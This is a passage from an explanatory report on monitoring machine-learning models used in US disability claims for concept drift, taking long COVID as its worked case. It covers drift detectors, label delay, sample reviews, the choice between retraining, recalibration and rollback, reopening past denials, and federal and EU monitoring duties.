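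Small subgroups also make drift hard to detect. If a subgroup has 20 hearings a quarter and its allowances go from nine to 12, its allowance rate rises from 45% to 60%. The standard error of that difference is about 16 points, so chance alone could easily produce the 15-point rise.

A rise in reversals is more convincing evidence of drift if it persists within the same states and judges, if the number and kind of people who appeal have not changed, and if judges are relying on evidence that was already in the file at the initial decision. Even then, the model may not be the cause, because examiners could have made the same errors without it. Comparing reversals for the claims with hidden scores against the others would help show whether the model contributed.

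A flat reversal rate can be just as misleading. If examiners start denying more valid long COVID claims and those claimants are too ill to appeal, the extra errors are not counted in the rate.

### Detectors that watch the error rate

Once labels do arrive, an agency can monitor the model's errors directly. The best-known detector is the Drift Detection Method, which João Gama and three co-authors published in 2004. It goes through the labelled cases in order and keeps a running error rate, p, over everything since it started. After i cases, the standard error is

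s = √(p(1 − p) / i)

If nothing changes, p settles down and s shrinks. The method stores the values of p and s from the moment when their sum was lowest, as p_min and s_min, and raises an alarm when

p + s ≥ p_min + 3 s_min

A lower threshold, with 2 in place of 3, gives a warning.

In the invented agency, long COVID raises the model's overall error from 10% to 10.3%. Assume one stable quarter of 100,000 labelled claims before the change, and errors that arrive exactly as often as expected. At the end of the stable quarter, p_min is 10% and

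s_min = √(0.10 × 0.90 / 100,000) = 0.00095

or 0.095 percentage points. The alarm threshold is therefore 10% + 3 × 0.095, which is 10.285% before rounding the standard error. After k further quarters, the running error rate is

p = (10% + k × 10.3%) / (k + 1)

| Quarters since the change | Labelled claims | p | s | p + s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 10.000% | 0.095% | 10.095% |
| 1 | 200,000 | 10.150% | 0.068% | 10.218% |
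| 2 | 300,000 | 10.200% | 0.055% | 10.255% |
| 3 | 400,000 | 10.225% | 0.048% | 10.273% |
| 4 | 500,000 | 10.240% | 0.043% | 10.283% |
| 5 | 600,000 | 10.250% | 0.039% | 10.289% |

The sum is just short of the threshold after four quarters and crosses it early in the fifth. In practice, chance could move the alarm by several quarters because the sum rises slowly near the threshold. The warning, at 10.19%, would come in the first quarter after the change, but a threshold that low also produces more false warnings.

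The method is slow here because the stable quarter remains in the average forever and dilutes the new errors. Comparing the first new quarter with the stable one gives a difference of 0.3 points, which is 2.2 times its standard error of 0.135. That would be significant at the 5% level in a single test, but it would not be a convincing alarm for an agency that runs such a test every quarter on many groups.

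The running minimum can also cause false alarms early on. Software often begins checking after 30 cases. With a 10% error rate, there is a 4% chance that the first 30 contain no errors. If that happens, p_min and s_min are both zero, and the next error sets off an alarm.

Monitoring a smaller group helps far more than adjusting the formula. The earlier invented example used code 1360, the impairment code that long COVID shares with other infections. For this code, a model that denies every claim is wrong on 20% of 250 claims before the change and 36% of 1,250 afterwards. Applied to this code alone, the Drift Detection Method has a threshold of 27.6% and is expected to raise an alarm after about 126 new labelled claims, a tenth of the way through the first quarter.

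ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, deals with the dilution in a different way. Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published it in 2007. It keeps a window of recent results and considers many ways of splitting it into an older part, with n₀ cases, and a newer part, with n₁. If the error rates of the two parts differ by more than a threshold ε, it drops the oldest data and repeats the check. The window therefore grows while the error rate is steady and shrinks after a change. In its basic form, with n cases in the window,

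ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / (2m) ), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

and δ sets how much risk of a false alarm the user accepts.

Bifet and Gavaldà chose a strict threshold to account for repeated checking, which makes ADWIN less sensitive to small changes. With δ = 0.05 and a window of one stable quarter and one new quarter, m is 50,000 and ε is about 1.3 percentage points, more than four times the change in the invented agency. Waiting longer does not solve the problem, because the only stable data are the first 100,000 claims. That keeps m below 100,000 and ε above 0.9 points, so in expectation ADWIN would never detect this change. A tighter formula that uses the observed variance of the errors lowers the threshold to about 0.5 points after one new quarter, which is still too high.

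ADWIN would do better with a larger change. If the error rate rose from 10% to 12%, ADWIN would be expected to cut its window after about 25,000 new claims, and its estimate would soon reflect the new conditions.

Neither detector accounts for label delay. If every label takes two quarters to arrive, the Drift Detection Method raises its alarm in the seventh quarter after the change instead of the fifth. By then the invented model has scored about 6,200 long COVID claims. If its scores decide them, about 2,500 people have been wrongly denied. Both detectors also process labels in the order they arrive. Since allowances tend to arrive first, the model's error rate for a group it wrongly denies could look higher in the early labels than it really is.

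### Drift during the wait for labels

Most research on data streams assumes that each label arrives straight after the prediction. In *DT-GOL*, Wang, You and colleagues (2026) give an example in which labels arrive 500 steps late and drift begins at step 5,000. For the next 500 steps, the model keeps learning from labels that belong to the old conditions while it makes predictions under the new ones. They call this period the "blind adaptation zone" and argue that detectors that rely on labels fail when the delay is long.

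In the invented agency, labels arrive two quarters late, so 200,000 claims come in before the first label for a claim made after the change. They include 2,000 long COVID claims, of which 800 should be allowed. No detector based on outcomes, however well tuned, can react during this period.

Wang and colleagues infer temporary labels for new cases from their positions relative to old ones. In their experiments on real and artificial data, this worked better than earlier methods, especially under concept drift. The method seems risky for a new illness, though, because a long COVID claim with fatigue and a normal X-ray may lie closest to old claims that examiners rightly denied. Its temporary label would then be "deny", and training on that label would reinforce the model's original mistake.

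Solozobov simulated waits of 30 to 180 days on the card-fraud data described earlier. A combined monitor that needed no labels detected every case of covariate shift and of mixed drift, however long the wait. Solozobov also scored how well the available evidence supports continued use of the model. After 60 days the score was 0.418 with no drift and 0.242 with concept drift.

An agency waiting for outcomes could not calculate the drop to 0.242 from the monitor, because the monitor cannot detect concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged. The simulation presumably used information about the injected drift that nobody would have in practice. The score without drift is more relevant, because it shows evidence losing value just by getting older. Solozobov does not specify how low that score should fall before an agency acts, and states that the threshold has to be determined within each deployment.

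The length of the delay matters mainly in comparison with the speed of the drift. Awad and Sengar (2026), in *When Does Oversampling Help?*, divide one by the other:

ρ = label delay / duration of the drift

If long COVID's share of claims grew over eight quarters and labels took two quarters to arrive, ρ would be 0.25, and the agency would have some labels from the early part of the drift before the drift ended. If the growth took four quarters and the agency waited eight quarters for hearing results, ρ would be 2, and the drift would have ended a year before the first of those results came in.

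Awad and Sengar tested 15 classifiers on six artificial and six real data streams. On the artificial streams, ρ was 0.25, 1 or 2. They compared two ways of coping with late labels when one class is rare. Re-evaluation updates the prediction for a case still waiting for its label as the model learns from other labels. Oversampling adds artificial examples of the rare class to the training data. Re-evaluation recovered the performance lost to the delay on streams with active drift, but made no difference on stable ones. Oversampling gave a measurable further benefit in only one configuration of the real data. One possible reason is that the artificial examples copy the rare class as it was before the drift.

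These experiments are about adapting to drift more than detecting it, and their longest delay on real data was only 1% of the stream. For an agency with 20 quarters of claims, a two-quarter delay is 10%, so the results may be too optimistic for disability decisions. A new prediction also helps a claimant only if it comes before the agency acts on the old one.

### Reviewing a sample of claims

Instead of waiting for appeals, an agency can ask experienced reviewers to decide a random sample of recent claims again, without showing them the model's score or the examiner's decision. This shortens the label delay to weeks, and because the sample is random, the result doesn't depend on who appeals.

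A simple random sample is an inefficient way to study a small group. Long COVID makes up 1% of the invented agency's claims, so the agency would have to sample about 5,000 claims to get 50 long COVID claims on average. A sample of that size has only about an even chance of including 50 or more, and a 95% chance would require roughly 6,200 claims. In a stratified sample, the agency divides the claims into groups and draws from each separately, so it can get 50 long COVID claims by drawing exactly 50 from that group. At two hours a claim, reviewing those 50 would take 100 hours, compared with 10,000 hours for the random sample of 5,000.

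Fifty claims are enough to detect an error of this size. Suppose the reviewers find that the model was right on 30 of them, or 60%. The usual 95% interval is

0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 50) = 0.60 ± 0.136

or about 46% to 74%. It is wide, but it excludes the 90% accuracy that the model achieves on other claims. To narrow the margin to five points either way, the agency would have to review about 270 of the 1,000 claims.

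The agency must weight each group by its share of the caseload when it combines them. If it also reviews 450 other claims and finds 405 correct, the model was right on 435 of 500, or 87%. But long COVID claims are 10% of this sample and only 1% of the caseload, so the correct estimate of overall accuracy is 0.01 × 60% + 0.99 × 90% = 89.7%.

Finding the 50 claims may be the hardest part, since no SSA code or flag now identifies them. Searching the files for "long COVID" and its synonyms would find some, but an accuracy of 60% on those would be weak evidence of the accuracy for people whose files mention only fatigue and brain fog. The agency could add a second group of files with typical symptoms and no clear cause. If one in ten of these turned out to be long COVID claims, finding 50 would take about 500 reviews, still far fewer than 5,000.

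Reviewers can make the same mistakes as the people they check. They have the same training and follow the same instructions, and if those instructions don't explain how to judge post-exertional malaise, they may all give it too little weight. Suppose that 20 of the 50 sampled claims are valid but the reviewers recognise only ten. They would conclude that the model was right on 40 of 50, or 80%, with an interval from 69% to 91%. The interval now includes 90%, so the agency might reasonably decide that nothing was wrong.

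A larger sample would not fix this, because it would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure. Agreement between two reviewers is also weak evidence if both learned from the same guidance, but frequent disagreement would at least show that the standard is unclear.

The agency can make the reviewers' errors less similar to the examiners'. It could include doctors who treat long COVID among the reviewers, or ask reviewers to obtain missing tests before they decide. It could also add to the sample claims that judges later allowed on evidence already in the original file, and count how many the reviewers would have denied. Judges can be wrong too, and they see only people who appealed, so their decisions are an imperfect check on the reviewers. Still, if the reviewers denied half of those claims, the agency would have good reason to distrust a reassuring result from the rest of the sample.

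## What to do when drift is found

The right response to drift depends on its cause. Retraining can help if the correct decision for a file has changed, but if a scanner has been dropping pages, it only fits the model to incomplete files. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* criticises monitoring that ends with an alarm, because staff can't tell from an alarm whether to recalibrate, retrain or go back to an earlier model.

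### Finding the cause

| Cause | Evidence for it | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Data fault | The model's input differs from the original file | Repair the data and keep the model |
| Changed case mix | Accuracy is steady within each familiar group, but the groups' shares have changed | Reweight old cases, or leave the model alone |
| Changed relation between input and correct output | Careful reviewers reach a different answer on the same recorded input | Recalibrate, or retrain on recent labels |
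| New case type | Recent files contain terms or combinations that old files lacked | Send these claims to examiners and collect labels |

It makes sense to look for a data fault first, because the check is quick and needs no outcome data. Someone can compare 50 recent files with what the model received. Sadeghian and colleagues automate part of this work. Their software flags the data if an input's mean or variance moves more than three standard deviations from its baseline, if too many entries are missing, or if a value stops changing. When they replaced inputs with random values, the software caught 99.9% of the corrupted cases. It caught only 0.5% when they changed the units of some inputs and deleted a few entries, a subtler fault designed to evade it.

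Checks for missing data can flag a real change as a fault. When clinics closed in 2020, more files lacked lung test results because fewer patients had been tested. Only the original file can show whether the test never took place or the scanner lost the page.

The agency can check whether the correct output has changed by asking reviewers to decide old and new files with the same recorded entries, without telling them what examiners decided. For example, reviewers might get 100 files from 2019 and 100 from 2022, all recorded as "fatigue, normal blood tests". Examiners had allowed ten of the 2019 files. If the reviewers allow ten of the old files and 40 of the new ones, the old labels are still correct and the new files must differ in some way the model's inputs don't record, so the agency needs to add an input. If the reviewers allow 40 of each, the standard or the medical knowledge has changed,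 and the agency must correct the old labels before using them again.

Several causes can be present at once, as with long COVID, so one response may not suit every affected claim.

### Repairing, reweighting and recalibrating

After fixing a data fault, the agency should score the affected claims again and remove the faulty records from its training data.

If only the mix has changed, past decisions are still a good guide, and the agency can count old claims in their new proportions. Each old claim with input x gets the weight

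w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

This turns an average over old claims into an average over new ones:

Σₓ P_old(x) w(x) ℓ(x) = Σₓ P_new(x) ℓ(x)

where ℓ(x) is the model's expected loss on input x, which must be the same before and after the change. Statisticians have used this correction since at least 2000, when Hidetoshi Shimodaira published a version that weights the log-likelihood. If shoulder injuries rise from 2% to 6% of claims, each old shoulder claim counts three times and every other claim counts about 0.96 times.

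No old claim contains "long COVID", so P_old(x) is zero for these files, the formula divides by zero, and there is nothing to weight. Having only a few old examples is almost as bad. Suppose that five of the invented agency's 100,000 old claims came from people with a similar illness after another infection, and that the agency treats them as examples of long COVID. Because long COVID now makes up 1% of claims, each of the five would count 200 times, and a single mistaken denial among them would have as much influence as 200 mistaken denials. Weighting by symptoms instead would make things worse, since it would increase the influence of old fatigue claims that examiners rightly denied.

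Recalibration keeps the model and adjusts its scores to match recent frequencies. It can fully correct label shift. In the earlier invented example with scores of 0.2 and 0.8, the share of claims that warranted an allowance rose from 50% to 80%, so the odds rose from 1 to 4. Multiplying each score's odds by four turns 0.2 into 0.5 and 0.8 into 0.94, matching the frequencies in the second quarter.

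Recalibration does little for long COVID claims. Suppose a model gives a score of 0.12 to 1,000 long COVID claims, 400 of them valid, and to 20,000 other claims, 2,400 of them valid. Including the long COVID claims raises the share of valid claims from 12% to 13.3%, so the recalibrated score would barely change. Recalibrating long COVID claims separately would give the correct score of 0.40, but every claim in the group would receive it. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model would still deny all 400 valid long COVID claims.

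### Retraining on recent labels

Retraining lets a model learn relations that were absent from its old data, provided that the new labels are plentiful and correct. In *A Comprehensive Drift-Adaptive Framework for Sustaining Model Performance in COVID-19 Detection*, Ganitidis, Athanasiou and colleagues (2025) measured how much new labels help a model that detects COVID-19 from recorded coughs. They used two collections of recordings, with 1,461 and 1,996 usable samples, developing the model on roughly the earliest 70% of each and testing it on the rest. AUROC fell from 0.69 to 0.61 in one collection and from 0.67 to 0.60 in the other.

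A drift alarm then triggered one of two kinds of retraining. The first, which used no new labels, trained the model to classify old coughs correctly while making its internal representation of new coughs resemble that of old ones. The second, active learning, added labels for new recordings the model was uncertain about.

The researchers judged both methods by balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy on infected people and its accuracy on uninfected people. According to the abstract, the label-free method improved balanced accuracy by up to 22% and 24% in the two collections, and active learning improved it by up to 30% and 60%. These figures are the largest gains, not averages, and the paper's results section gives different maximums for the label-free method. A comparison with random selection provides stronger evidence for active learning. In the first collection, active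 learning beat retraining on the same number of randomly chosen recordings in 36 of 40 batches.

In the second collection, where the share of infected people had risen from 12% to 80%, the label-free method sometimes made the model worse for a while. Making new recordings resemble old ones may be a mistake when that share differs so much between them. At the invented agency, a rule that picks uncertain claims, those with scores near 0.5, would skip long COVID claims scored at 0.12, so staff would have to choose those claims by their content.

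Ganitidis and colleagues warn that mislabelled samples could harm a retrained model. This is the main danger of retraining on long COVID claims. In the earlier invented example, examiners allowed only 100 of the first 1,000 claims, and retraining on those decisions lowered the score from 0.12 to 0.10. If the lower score makes examiners more doubtful, they may allow fewer claims the next quarter, and the model would then be retrained on those decisions too.

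The old model matches the examiners' decisions on 900 of the 1,000 claims, the same 90% accuracy as elsewhere, so a rule that permits retraining only after accuracy has fallen wouldn't reveal the problem. The agency should therefore keep early long COVID decisions out of the training data until it has checked them, and use labels from blind reviews of a stratified sample instead.

Correct labels would raise the score to about 0.40, but the model still couldn't separate the 400 valid claims from the other 600 using only the three terms in the invented files. The agency needs new inputs to do that, such as how a person's capacity changes over several days. Changing the inputs means redesigning the model, as Crosskey and colleagues did with the model that identifies long COVID patients.

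### Comparing retraining, alerts and rollback

Most research on adapting to drift considers only whether to retrain. Sadeghian and colleagues tested a system that can also alert a person or roll back to an earlier model. It retrains only if a detector has flagged drift, at least 70% of the cases in the training window have labels, and accuracy has fallen by a set amount. If the detector has flagged drift but another condition is not met, the system alerts staff and keeps the current model.

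A retrained model has to pass a trial. It handles one case in five until enough labels arrive, then all cases for a second period. The system restores the old model if the new one does worse by more than a set margin or if the incoming data look corrupted. If the data look corrupted, the system also blocks retraining until they have been clean for a while or a time limit runs out.

The researchers compared this system with six other policies on 13 data streams, including electricity prices, flight delays and insect sensors. The score was the number of correct predictions minus a penalty for every retraining, alert and rollback, measured in wrong predictions. When the penalty for a retraining equaled one wrong prediction, a simpler policy had the highest average score on every stream, either retraining on a schedule or retraining at every alarm. The researchers had expected their own system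 to do best throughout.

On four streams, the system clearly beat both of those policies and doing nothing, but only when the weight given to retraining fell within a certain range. For forest cover data, one retraining had to count as much as 146 to 1,706 errors. Frequent retraining did better at lower weights, and leaving the model alone did better at higher ones.

Rollback was supposed to help most with corrupted data. On the stream with the subtle fault, the system rolled back after the fault began in 22 of 30 runs. Yet out of about 539,000 cases, it made roughly 25,800 fewer correct predictions, net of costs, than retraining at every alarm. It did make fewer premature updates. Over 30 runs on one stream, it retrained 60 times before the researchers introduced the drift, compared with 510 times for retraining at every alarm. Some of those early retrainings may have been justified, since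 the underlying data already contained real drift.

These rankings may not hold for disability decisions, where a wrong denial and a wrong allowance have different consequences. The study's timing formula is more useful to an agency because it includes three waits for labels, one to collect training data and one for each of the trial's two stages. With labels arriving two quarters late, the invented agency would need at least six quarters to confirm a new model, and about 6,000 people with long COVID would apply in that time. Blind reviews could cut each wait to weeks. Running the new model in parallel during the trial, without using its scores, would also be fairer than randomly choosing which model affects each claimant.

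Restoring an earlier model fixes a bad update, but it can't help with a new illness like long COVID if every earlier version was trained on claims decided before 2020.

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* describes a system that chooses among more responses under a budget. It estimates the probabilities of covariate shift, concept drift and drift within a subgroup, and it buys labels for a random sample of recent cases. From these labels it calculates an upper bound on the current error:

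upper bound = error rate in the sample + margin for chance

If the bound is within a limit (20% in the main experiments), the system keeps predicting and makes only low-cost corrections. Otherwise, it hands cases to people and schedules a rollback or retraining. In the study's units, a recalibration costs 0.2, a handover 0.3, a rollback 1.5, a retraining 12 and each label 0.05.

The table gives the results on tissue images from a series of hospitals.

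| Policy | Safety violations | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms only | 46 | 3.2 |
| Retraining on a schedule | 9 | 41.5 |
| Continuous adaptation without labels | 3 | 58.0 |
| The system without the upper bound | 7 | 18.7 |
| The full system | 0 | 24.6 |

The full system also had the fewest violations on the other two streams, with one violation on one stream and none on the other. Comparing its two versions suggests that much of its advantage came from the sampled labels. But the costs are in the study's own units, and an agency with different costs could get a different ranking.

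For the invented agency, which group it samples would matter more than the formula. The model's overall error is 10.3%, so with enough labels the bound would stay below 20% and the system would treat the model as safe. If the agency sampled only long COVID claims, where the error is 40%, the system would stop using the model. The study allows separate samples for separate groups, but someone has to define the groups first. Its list of drift types also omits data faults and new case types.

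### Sending claims to examiners

Human review is the only response that can protect claimants while the agency works out what went wrong. The agency would stop using the model's score for any file that mentions long COVID or a synonym. This is a small change for a fast track like QDD, but it is urgent where the score leads directly to denials.

The penalty of 0.3 units for handing a claim to an examiner is misleading here. At two hours a claim, 1,000 long COVID claims would take 2,000 hours a quarter, or about four full-time examiners. If half of these claims never name the illness, and one in ten files with similar symptoms and no clear cause turns out to be long COVID, examiners would have to review 5,000 files to find the other 500. Together with the 500 claims that do name it, that would take 11,000 hours a quarter, or about 22 examiners. SSA had 1.216 million initial disability claims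 pending in July 2024, up from 523,000 in 2017, according to the National Academy of Social Insurance, which attributes the backlog to understaffing and high turnover. Without extra staff, sending these claims to examiners would make other people wait longer.

Examiners must also form their own judgement. The National Academy of Social Insurance's task force describes automation bias, the mostly unconscious habit of deferring to a computer's recommendation. The bias may be slight while staff are still testing a new tool, then grow as they get used to it, particularly if they are overworked. An examiner who sees a score of 0.12 and has 20 minutes for the file is unlikely to catch the model's errors.

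Hiding the score may not be enough. The task force points out that if a tool highlights only evidence in favour of an allowance, an examiner may treat an empty screen as a reason to deny. A model that has never learned to recognise post-exertional malaise in medical records could produce many empty screens. For the affected claims, it would be safer to switch off the highlights as well, and to give examiners guidance on the illness so that they don't miss the same evidence.

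### Correcting past decisions

Repairing the model helps later applicants, but not people the agency has already denied. To find them, the agency needs a record of each claim's score, the model version and input that produced it, and how the score was used. It can then list the denials from the start of the drift until the repair, and search the original files for names of the illness and typical groups of symptoms. SSA's old COVID-19 flag is incomplete, but the agency could use it to find some additional claims from before March 2024.

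Waiting for appeals would miss many of these people. The task force estimates that 48% of appealed initial denials eventually become allowances, and it notes that many other claimants who might have succeeded drop out. When the detector in the earlier example raised an alarm, the invented agency had already scored about 6,200 long COVID claims and wrongly denied about 2,500 people. Reviewing all 6,200 claims would take 12,400 hours and correct roughly two wrong denials for every five files. As in a sample review, the reviewers should not see the old score and should ask for missing tests.

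Early detection is more valuable because SSA has limited time to reopen past decisions. Under section 404.988 of its regulations, the agency can reopen a Disability Insurance decision for any reason within 12 months of the notice of the initial decision, and for good cause within four years. For Supplemental Security Income, the limit for good cause is two years. New and material evidence counts as good cause, but a change in legal interpretation alone does not. At average waits in fiscal year 2025, a hearing decision came about 525 days after the initial one, so an agency that relied on hearings to discover a problem would have missed the 12-month period. By 2026, the ordinary four-year limit had passed for denials from 2021, although the regulations allow some later corrections, such as when the error is plain from the evidence already in the file.

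Claimants also need to know that the agency is reviewing their case. The notice should explain in plain words that software may have affected the decision, which new evidence would help, and how to get assistance. Some recipients will have trouble concentrating or completing forms, so the agency should reopen claims itself where it can, instead of asking them to apply for a review. Someone who has since recovered may still be owed benefits if they were unable to work for at least 12 months.

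### Duties to monitor

The main federal rule in the United States is memorandum M-25-21 from the White House budget office (OMB). AGORA, a register of AI policies, dates it 3 April 2025 (*Memo 25-21*, 2025). The memo covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. A system can be high-impact even if a person oversees the decision. An automatic denial would clearly count, but a tool that only helps examiners search medical records is harder to classify because its output may not be a principal basis for the decision.

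For high-impact AI, the memorandum requires testing before deployment, an impact assessment, and "ongoing monitoring for performance and potential adverse impacts" (quoted in ML Strategies, 2025). Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* adds that agencies must offer remedies or appeals to people affected by AI-enabled decisions, and must publish any waivers with a justification. Each agency's chief AI officer must set up a process for measuring and evaluating how these systems perform over time.

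Agencies had 365 days, until April 2026, to document that they follow the minimum practices. If a high-impact use doesn't comply, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. The memorandum has no known repeal, and agencies used its "high-impact" category in their 2025 inventories. Most entries in that category included no statement about continuing monitoring.

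Under the European Union's AI Act, systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits are high-risk. Article 72 requires the provider of such a system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to monitor its operation. If the organisation has reason to think that the use presents a risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend the use. A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules for these systems from August 2026 to December 2027.

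The National Academy of Social Insurance's task force recommends nonbinding safeguards specific to SSA. It says SSA should never use AI as the final authority for denying benefits, and should keep people in charge of disability decisions, reduce bias, and improve fairness. To support this, it proposes tools that outsiders can test, stricter purchasing rules, privacy protection, and internal and external oversight, possibly including an AI ethics officer.

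The task force advises SSA to monitor a model's accuracy, confirm that examiners still exercise independent judgement, simplify appeals, and look for other ways to discover wrong decisions. It also recommends that staff use any time AI saves them to work on claims with little medical evidence. These would include many long COVID claims, particularly those from people who were not tested for the original infection and rarely saw a doctor afterwards.
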